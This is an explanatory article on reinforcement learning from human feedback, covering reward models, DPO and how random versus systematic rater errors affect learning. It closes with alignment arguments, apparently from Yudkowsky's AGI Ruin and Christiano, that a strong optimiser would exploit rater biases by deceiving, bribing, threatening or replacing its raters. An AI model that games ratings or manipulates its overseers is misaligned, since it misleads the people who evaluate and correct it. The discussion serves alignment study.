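# Learning reliable behaviour from noisy human feedback

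## How agents are trained on human judgements

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people's judgements of a system's behaviour define what the system should do. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would choose, and the first system trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which continues a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Human raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT made the method famous, and *Safe Inference-Time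 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

Human judges make mistakes. They misclick, get tired, disagree with each other, and sometimes prefer an answer for a bad reason. All of this enters the training data along with their good judgements. How much harm it does depends on the kind of mistake and on how training uses each judgement.

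The *teacher* is the person, or the system standing in for one, whose feedback trains the agent. Training changes the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing outputs or actions. For example, a chatbot's policy gives a probability to every possible reply, and a robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands.

### Why people teach goals instead of writing them down

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number (the *reward*) for what it did, and training shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. Someone has to supply that reward, which is harder for some tasks than others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that games come with a score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't, and users have only an implicit understanding of what doing them well means. *Deep Reinforcement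 Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "clean" that way. A rough formula is easy to write, but the robot will often score well on it while behaving in a way the person is unhappy with.

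An alternative is to demonstrate the task and train the agent to imitate the demonstration. This works when the teacher can do the task, but people cannot demonstrate, for example, how to move a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one.

A teacher who cannot perform a task may still recognise a good performance. The teacher could rate each performance, for example from 1 to 7, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They therefore asked people which of two short video clips was better. This kind of judgement, called a *preference comparison*, has become the standard form of feedback in RLHF.

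Training on human judgements assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues, who state this assumption, note that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, though asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier. Where the assumption holds, people can teach behaviour they can neither perform nor specify. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

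### RLHF step by step

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The InstructGPT team later used much the same procedure, so summarisation is a convenient example of it.

The researchers began with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including this starting model, the current policy and the post's author. They sent these in pairs to hired labellers, who picked the better summary in each pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank four to nine replies at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

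Next comes the *reward model*, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the teacher's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the teacher will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

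Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the teacher's recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the teacher's choice. In the example, a vote for A adds a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31. A vote for B therefore narrows the gap between the scores more than a vote for A widens it, and the two effects balance when 73% of the votes go to A.

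The last step needs no human at all. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score, so that the full reward for summary y of post x is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

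Here π is the policy in training, π_start is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be right.

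Stiennon and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, to 0.05 in their main runs. A summary that the new policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the starting model was then loses 0.05 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.35 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary that scores 0.35 points higher than another should win about 59% of comparisons between them. A modest gain in predicted approval can therefore offset the penalty for a very large change in behaviour. The penalty is the same whether the gain is real or comes from an error in the reward model.

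### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can learn from the comparisons directly. Their starting point is a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised reward above gives each output its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same equation also runs backwards. Any policy implies a reward for each output, equal to β ln(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, which leaves

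$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy until this formula gives the teacher's recorded choices a high probability. The policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the starting model in the formula serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as PPO or better. DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from the same comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and a wrong comparison now affects the policy directly.

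Developers now combine these methods with others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with *verifiers*, automatic checkers that mark an output right or wrong. The lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes many rounds of this, in which a reward model or a judging language model scores new outputs and the developers train on the results. Judging models also make errors, and the model being trained can learn from them. People still supply some of the judgements. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

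### A teacher who sometimes answers at random

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes by the teacher. If two summaries score 2 and 1, the teacher has a 27% chance of picking the worse one under the formula. But this chance falls quickly as the gap between the scores grows. It is below 1% at a gap of 5 and almost zero at a gap of 10.

People are not like that. Someone who has been comparing clips for three hours will now and then hit the wrong key, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Written into the formula, this gives

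$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.9 \times \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so on an obvious pair the teacher errs 5% of the time, and the predicted probability always stays between 5% and 95%. (Raters in the OpenAI projects disagreed with one another far more often than 5% of the time, though many of their pairs were close.) The change is slight for the pair with scores of 2 and 1, from 0.73 to 0.71, but it matters for obvious pairs. If the gap is 10 and the teacher picks the worse output by accident, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 for that one vote, and the fitting procedure will distort other scores to reduce it. With the 10% allowance, the loss is 3.0 and hardly rises further however wide the gap becomes, so one mistake does little damage.

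The allowance covers slips that could happen on any clip. It does nothing about a teacher who reliably gets one sort of clip wrong.

### Random and systematic errors

Calling a judgement wrong requires a standard to compare it with. Here, *ground truth* means the judgement that the designers intend, which the teacher's feedback only approximates. Stiennon and colleagues were unusually explicit that a good summary was one the researchers considered good. They hired labellers only because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. In other projects the intended judgement is harder to define, and some apparent errors may be honest disagreements about values.

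A *random error* is a wrong label that is equally likely for all inputs and outputs that have the same true label. A *systematic error* is a wrong label that recurs whenever the input or output has some feature.

In a hypothetical example, two raters, Anna and Ben, each compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In 900 of the pairs, the longer summary is better. Anna judges quality well but misclicks on 100 pairs scattered across the set. Ben always chooses the longer summary. Both get 100 labels wrong, so they have the same *flip rate* (the share of comparisons that come out reversed) of 10%, and counting mistakes in a spot check would not distinguish them.

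A reward model learns different things from Anna's and Ben's labels. Nothing about the summaries predicts where Anna made mistakes, so the most accurate rule the model can learn from her labels is still her sense of quality. Ben always chooses the longer summary, so a reward model that only counts words will predict all his choices, and a policy trained against it will learn to pad its summaries.

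Real teachers make both kinds of error, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes a case in between. Under the formula, errors are more likely when two outputs are close in quality, so the chance of an error depends on the outputs, but the better output is always more likely to be chosen.

Stiennon and colleagues found a slight bias towards length in people's judgements of summaries, and a stronger one in a reward model trained on such judgements. They had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether the edited version was preferred. Human evaluators preferred it 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. For the larger reward model, the figures were 83% and 63%. The InstructGPT team suspected that their model's habit of hedging on simple questions had a similar cause. They had told labellers to reward humility about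 uncertain facts, but the labellers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model learned to do the same.

Much of the mathematics of RLHF does not account for such errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the usual model, in which feedback depends on the person, the example and random noise, and then lists ways in which it fails. Mistakes can be correlated across raters, for instance when instructions push all of them towards evasive answers. The reward model also learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, as when people approved of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

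### Why nobody can check every output

The behaviours at issue here are *high-dimensional*, which means that the space of possible texts, programs or movements is so large that a teacher sees only a tiny part of it. Misclicks therefore cannot be averaged out by having the teacher judge every possible output many times. A summary in the Reddit project can be up to 48 word pieces long, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces there are about 10^225 different strings of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and two samples from a policy will seldom be identical.

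Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which cover at most about 130,000 summaries. The policy then trained for a million episodes, each with a new summary that only the reward model scored. Christiano and colleagues likewise had people judge less than 1% of their agents' interactions. Stiennon's team and the InstructGPT team usually paid for only one label per comparison, either to save money or to label more comparisons.

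The same output is rarely judged twice, so any correction has to come from feedback on other outputs. The reward model, or the policy itself under DPO, must apply what it learned from one summary to thousands of similar ones that nobody has read. Anna's slips may well cancel out, since her labels on similar summaries will mostly be right, but Ben's preference carries over unchanged. The practical problem is to work out, for a given teacher and task, when wrong feedback only slows learning and when it teaches the wrong thing.

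## Why random errors average out

Suppose a teacher marks outputs as good (+1) or bad (−1), and reverses a random share p of the marks by mistake. A good output then gets +1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, so its average mark is

$$(1-p)(+1) + p(-1) = 1 - 2p$$

Suppose good outputs should be marked +1 and bad outputs −1, but each mark is flipped at random with probability p. The marks then average 1 − 2p for a good output and −(1 − 2p) for a bad one. With a flip rate of 25%, these averages are +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. Errors move both averages towards zero, but while p is below one half, the first stays positive and the second negative, so a learner with enough marks can still tell good from bad. When p is one half, both averages are zero and the marks carry no information.

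A weaker average takes more marks to detect. Chance moves the average of n marks by about 1/√n, and this has to be small compared with 1 − 2p. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)²:

| Flip rate p | Remaining signal, 1 − 2p | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 times |

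Learning from Anna, who misclicks on 10% of pairs, therefore takes only somewhat more labels than learning from a perfect rater. The number needed becomes a serious problem when the flip rate gets close to one half. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) expresses the same relation as the number of clean labels that would be equally useful, which is about D(1 − 2p)² for D labels with flip rate p. At a flip rate of 25%, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit summarisation project would be as useful as about 16,000 clean ones.

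### Learning from examples that never repeat

Since outputs rarely repeat, errors have to cancel across different examples. Angluin and Laird (1988) showed how this can work in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Their example is a customs official who uses luggage searches, which sometimes give the wrong answer, to learn to recognise smugglers by their appearance.

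Take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Together these happen at the rate

$$d(1-p) + (1-d)p = p + d(1-2p)$$

The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, so its disagreement rate is the flip rate, p. If p is 25%, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 35% of the labels, and the correct rule with 25%. If p is 45%, the figures are 47% and 45%. The correct rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the official has to search many more travellers to detect the smaller difference.

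For N candidate rules, the official can be confident (with probability 1 − δ) of ending up with a rule whose error is at most e after

$$m = \frac{2}{e^2(1-2p)^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. Angluin and Laird's official wants an error of at most 20% with 98% confidence. With 1,000 candidate rules, that takes about 2,300 examples at a flip rate of 25% and 58,000 at 45%. With a million rules, the first figure rises only to 3,700, because m depends on the logarithm of N. A huge space of possible rules is thus much less of an obstacle than a flip rate close to one half.

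The official doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance, since the lowest disagreement rate among the rules is an estimate of it. However, Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple kinds of rule.

Errors average out like this only if they are random. In adversarial models, someone chooses the errors to do as much damage as possible. According to known results summarised in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at a fixed rate below one half, but a learner facing adversarial errors essentially can't get its own error rate below the rate of those errors. For example, a learner can overcome a 10% rate of random flips with more labels, but adversarial errors at the same rate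 can leave it wrong about 10% of the time however many labels it gets.

### More than two possible answers

When there are more than two possible labels, the correct one can be the most common even if most labels are wrong, because the errors are split among several wrong labels. Suppose people sort photographs into ten categories and get 80% of them wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong categories. The correct category still gets 20% of the labels, while each wrong one gets about 8.9%.

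With K categories and a share α of wrong labels, the correct category gets 1 − α and each wrong one α/(K − 1). The correct one is ahead as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten categories and 50% for two. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that this holds for uncertain cases too. If category k has probability P_k under correct labelling, it appears among the noisy labels with probability

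$$Q_k = \left(1 - \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\right)P_k + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}$$

Below the threshold, the bracket is positive, so the categories have the same order by Q as by P. A neural network whose estimates converge on the true label frequencies will therefore approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any special treatment of the errors. When Priebe and colleagues trained image classifiers on noisy labels for ten categories, accuracy fell slowly until the noise came close to 90%.

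The threshold drops if the mistakes are concentrated in one category. When Priebe and colleagues changed every wrong label to the next category in the list, the threshold fell back to 50%, because all the wrong labels for a given category were then the same. This is always true of a preference comparison, which has only one wrong answer. Preference comparisons therefore tolerate less noise than results from image classifiers suggest.

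Unequal error rates can also change the majority verdict on borderline cases, though not on clear ones. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that evenly spread errors are the only kind that preserves the most probable answer on every possible problem. Suppose careful judges would accept a borderline output 60% of the time, but the actual raters reject 30% of what they should accept and accept 10% of what they should reject. The raters will accept it 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the time, so the majority verdict changes. This happens even though the errors are random in the sense used here, because their chance depends only on the true label.

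### What random flips do to a reward model

If the teacher would prefer A with probability P, and a random share p of the choices come out reversed, the recorded label favours A with probability

$$Q = p + (1-2p)P$$

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate flip rates, and notes that the data determine p only if we assume it is below one half. A flip rate of 30% would produce the same labels as a flip rate of 70% with all preferences reversed. Christiano and colleagues' reward model allows for 10% random answers, which is the same formula with p = 5%.

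A reward model fitted without allowing for flipped labels learns Q, the probability that a label favours the better output after flips, instead of P, the probability before flips. With a flip rate of 25%, true score gaps of 1, 3 and 5 become fitted gaps of about 0.47, 0.98 and 1.08. The better output still scores higher, but all the gaps shrink, the largest most. No fitted gap can exceed about 1.1, because even the most obvious comparison is labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

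Under the usual KL penalty, halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty's weight β. Random flips shrink the rewards, so they tend to keep the policy closer to the model it started from, unless the developers rescale the rewards or reduce β.

Experiments show the same pattern. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of people's comparisons of chatbot replies, then trained reward models on it. These flips added to the human errors already in the dataset. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies fell to half its original size at 16% flips for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts the halfway point at 25% for small gaps and earlier for large ones. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply held up much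 better. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that predicted preferences drift towards 50–50 as more labels are flipped, and that they do so faster on datasets where the two replies are similar. A developer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss this loss of signal.

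With a fixed amount of data, random label errors do make the policy worse. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model by DPO on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. A separate reward model then compared its replies with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The win rate was 46% with 10% of labels flipped, 42% with 20% and 35% with 30%.

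More comparisons should make up for much of the noise in the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated comparisons, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from those a noiseless teacher would have given. The results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though a little less closely, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional samples.

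### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The best-known demonstration that neural networks can tolerate random errors is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues. They added more and more randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones, then tested the trained networks on clean data. Earlier experiments had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which made it hard to separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by losing correct ones.

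The experiments used three standard datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached about 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% at 10 to 1. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time at 5 to 1. The type of network mattered a lot. On MNIST at 100 to 1, a simple perceptron reached only about 40%.

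Even with 100 random labels for every clean one, the correct label can still be the most common, because random labels are sometimes right by chance. Among 100 random labels for a handwritten 7, about ten will be "7" and about ten will be each of the other digits. Adding the clean label gives "7" 11 of the 101 labels, or 10.9%, against 9.9% for each other digit. In total, 89% of the labels are wrong, just under the 90% threshold for ten categories. The margin was much larger in the ImageNet test. Five random labels spread over 1,000 categories rarely coincide, so the correct label was about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one.

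If comparisons were diluted in the same way, 51 out of every 101 labels would be right. That is a flip rate of 49.5%, so by the rule above, learning from them would take about 10,000 times as many labels as learning from clean data.

Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how networks train. Each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust, which fits this explanation. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as the noise increased.

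The networks needed more clean data as the noise grew. To reach 90% on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one and 10,000 with 50, so the total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The (1 − 2p)² rule implies a similar increase. Adding α random labels to each clean one reduces the signal to 1/(1 + α), so the total should grow as (1 + α)², which is a factor of 21 between these two cases.

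Another experiment on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, spread the errors unevenly. The researchers skewed the wrong labels towards the digits a network most often confuses with the correct one, the digits it least often confuses with the correct one, or digits picked at random. Accuracy stayed close to the level for evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. The choice of digits made little difference.

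The researchers mostly created their noisy data by giving the same images new random labels. This would be a poor model of feedback on outputs that never recur, so they repeated one test on MNIST using different images for the noisy labels and got essentially the same results.

In all these experiments, the wrong label could depend on the image's true category but never on the particular image. Rolnick and colleagues state this, along with their assumption that errors come from an unknown random process rather than an adversary. The same assumption matters in a later dispute about what their results imply for AI alignment.

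### Human errors depend on the image

Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption on real mistakes (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. They did the same for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with one worker per image. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain both the human labels and the official correct ones.

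Individual workers got about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong. Taking the majority of the three labels for each image reduced this to 9%. If every image had been equally likely to attract a mistake and workers had erred independently, the majority would have been wrong at most about 8% of the time. The mistakes therefore clustered to some extent, partly because some categories are harder than others. For instance, workers mistook cars and trucks for each other far more often than they made most other mistakes.

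Wei and colleagues tested whether errors also depend on the particular image. They used a neural network to sort the images in each category into five groups of similar images. The five groups of deer images had different patterns of mistakes. If errors depended only on the true category, the chance of differences this large would be about 10⁻³⁶.

Human labelling errors made learning harder than artificial ones. The researchers generated artificial errors with the same average rates for each category as the human ones and trained the same network on both. Accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher with the artificial errors than with the ordinary human labels. The gap was 9 points for a deliberately bad set, which used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had made a mistake, so that 40% of its labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only about 1 point, and on CIFAR-10 one training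 method designed for noisy labels did slightly better on the human errors.

Some of the answers counted as mistakes were arguably correct. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

### When the average flip rate is misleading

Once errors depend on the input, an overall flip rate below one half is no longer enough for the learner to find the correct rule. Angluin and Laird gave an example in 1988. Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, and the correct rule accepts both. Input a turns up 10% of the time and is mislabelled 60% of the time. Input b turns up 90% of the time and is mislabelled 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong. But a rule that accepts b and rejects a disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so the learner will choose it over the correct rule, and more data makes that choice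 more certain.

Zhu and colleagues generalised this. For an input x with a definite correct answer and two possible labels, they define the signal strength as 1 − 2p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the label is flipped, and set it to zero when the wrong label is the more common one. A learner's extra error then has two parts. The first shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the signal strength. The second comes from inputs where the signal is zero, and more data from the same source cannot remove it. They also proved that if the learner has no further information about the errors, ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case.

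On CIFAR-10N, the second part seems to be small. Even for the deliberately bad set, with 40% wrong labels, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the majority label was wrong for at most about 4% of images. They then took a network trained on images without labels, and used the noisy labels to train a simple linear classifier on its output. The classifier reached 98.7% accuracy with individual workers' labels and 95.7% with the bad set. Wei and colleagues had trained a whole network in the standard way and reached only 78% with the bad set.

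Most of the damage in the earlier study therefore came from how the network learned. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels much more easily than the linear classifier can. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this mathematically for a small convolutional network. At first the network fits the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, because the correct ones share a pattern. Later it memorises the wrong labels too, and gets worse on new data. Stopping training early can prevent this, so averaging out random errors depends partly on how long developers train the network.

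CIFAR-100N has clearer cases of a wrong majority. The label workers chose most often for images of streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong. Adding more workers who tend to make the same mistakes would not have corrected these labels.

Recent research has tried to imitate human errors more closely. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that artificial errors that depend on the image in randomly chosen ways may not resemble the mistakes of medical experts, so it generates errors from a model's predictions and uncertainty instead. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) introduces a measure of how much the error pattern varies between images of the same category. A value of zero means the error pattern depends only on the category, as in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues.

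Two studies from 2026 apply the distinction to preference comparisons. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, targeting either the closest pairs or the most clear-cut ones. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the most clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. The overall flip rate was the same both times, and every label in the targeted group was reversed, so which comparisons are wrong can matter as much as how many. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute more to what the model learns. This is a problem for RLHF because people are most likely to mislabel close pairs.

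Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which the true preference was a direction in feature space, and measured the error as the angle between that direction and the learned one. When all the labels were correct, the error was about 9 degrees. Randomly flipping 10% to 40% of the labels raised it to 22 degrees on average for plain DPO. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error was 34 degrees, and a standard correction for the overall flip rate left that error unchanged.

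## Why a good learner may copy systematic errors

By the standard of its training data, no reward model could do better than one that has learned Ben's habit of choosing the longer summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a warning about advanced AI on errors of this kind. It is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that a smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. The item is one dense paragraph, which breaks down into five premises:

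1. Human raters make mistakes that are regular enough to describe briefly and to predict.
2. The most accurate predictor of their answers therefore predicts their mistakes too.
3. Training on their answers brings a model close to that predictor.
4. A system that searches hard for outputs with high predicted ratings will find the ones that raters overrate.
5. If the system is powerful enough, some of those outputs are catastrophic.

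The claims about the best predictor and about training concern learning, so they apply even to a model that only labels photographs, while the claim about search concerns optimisation. Suppose a reward model is right about 99.9% of outputs but gives its highest scores to the other 0.1%, all of which are bad. An output picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the system instead generates 5,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is over 99%.

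Yudkowsky concludes that if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings that people assign, it would kill them. Item 18 on the same list explains that the extreme cases are so bad because a system can get a high rating by deceiving the raters, corrupting them, or replacing them with something that always approves. These options exist whatever algorithm does the searching, which is why Yudkowsky calls the problem a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser.

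Item 20 is a response to the hope that everything would be fine if training worked exactly as designed. It is not a prediction that RLHF will produce such a maximiser. Item 16 is an argument that training on a precise objective doesn't give a system that objective as its own goal. The example is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception.

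### Two decks of cards

An example adapted slightly from a 2024 online discussion of item 20 shows why the regularity of the errors matters. Every card in deck A is marked 0, and every card in deck B is marked 1. A dealer swaps a third of the cards between the decks, so deck A is now two-thirds 0s and deck B is two-thirds 1s. A learner studies the mixed decks, guessing each card before it appears, and then takes a test on the original decks.

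Suppose the dealer shuffles each mixed deck. For deck A, the learner does best by guessing 0 every time, which is right for two-thirds of the cards. Guessing 1 a third of the time, to match the proportions, would be right only five-ninths of the time. On the original decks, a learner who always guesses 0 for A and 1 for B gets every card right, even though a third of the training cards were wrong.

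Now suppose the dealer arranges deck A as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, and deck B as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. The error rate is still one third. But a learner who keeps track of the position can predict every card in the mixed decks, and will get every third card of the original decks wrong. More cards from the same dealer make the learner more confident in the pattern.

A learner too simple to count positions would miss the pattern in the arranged deck, always guess 0, and score 100% on the test. So the better learner does worse by the intended standard. This is unusual in machine learning, where developers mostly expect a more capable model to perform better.

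The data strongly favour the pattern. If the learner knows only that a third of the cards are 1s, recording the deck takes about 0.92 bits per card. If it knows the pattern, the cards need no further information. Even if stating the pattern takes an extra 20 bits, using it gives a shorter total description once the deck has 22 cards. Yudkowsky's claim that human errors are "compactly describable" matters because a learner needs to state a short description only once, and it then saves information on every later label. Scattered misclicks would each need a separate entry, and the list would not help with new cards.

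Most human errors are only partly systematic. For instance, a flattering tone might raise the chance that a rater approves a bad answer from 5% to 40%. A good predictor will learn that difference, but "bad" is still the most likely label for a flattering bad answer. If the tone raises the chance to 60% instead, the most likely label is "good", which is wrong.

### Predicting a person and judging like one

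With the card decks, the pattern of errors appears in the training data. Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization" deals with situations that the data don't cover. It considers a system trained on videos that people have labelled by content, and describes two ways the system could get the labels right.

A system that learns to label videos from human feedback could predict what label a person would assign. Or it could contain a model of how descriptions correspond to videos, roughly like the one in a person's brain, and use it to judge the video directly. The two methods give the same answers on ordinary videos of apples and oranges, but they may differ on a video that shows only a line of text offering $100 to whoever labels it an apple. A system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple", because a person might well take the money, while a system that judges the video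 directly will not, because the video shows no apple.

If nobody offered bribes in the training videos, both systems fit the labels equally well, and collecting more ordinary videos won't distinguish them. The difference matters most when a powerful search looks for the videos most certain to get the label "apple". If the system predicts how people label videos, the search would find videos containing bribes, threats and anything else that works on a human rater. With the other system, the search might still find strange images that exploit flaws in the model, but offering money would have no special advantage.

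Christiano suggested that the kind of system training produces depends on what the learning method treats as simple. A search for the shortest computer program would tend to find the predictor of people, because a short program can run for a very long time and could work out a person's reaction from a few general facts. A search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the direct judge, because every step of the computation adds to the circuit's size, and recognising the apple takes fewer steps than simulating someone recognising it. Training a neural network is not exactly either search, so the argument does not settle which kind of system it produces.

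Optimists note that present language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting human text, and that RLHF makes comparatively small adjustments afterwards. They argue that when a model lists bribery as a way to get good ratings, it is repeating an idea from its training text, which doesn't mean it is trying to get good ratings. Pessimists reply that bribing a rater is a simple idea, and that training on most of the internet will make human weaknesses easier for a model to predict.

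The KL penalty discourages outputs that the starting model would hardly ever produce, but web text is full of promises, threats and flattery, so the penalty doesn't rule them out. Current models don't routinely bribe their raters, as the optimists point out. But an empty promise from a chatbot is a poor way to get a high rating, so the absence of bribes is weak evidence about errors that are easier to exploit.

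Some researchers have tried to bring about the second kind of generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which grew out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, aims for the answers a person would give after learning from all the data the model has seen. The method would use machine learning only on questions similar to the training examples, and people would supervise how the model applies what it has learned to other questions. The post describes this as a research proposal, with too many open questions to count as an algorithm.

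### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

In his dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre accepted that ratings would contain systematic biases, but asked why a reward model that was a little off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than only somewhat bad.

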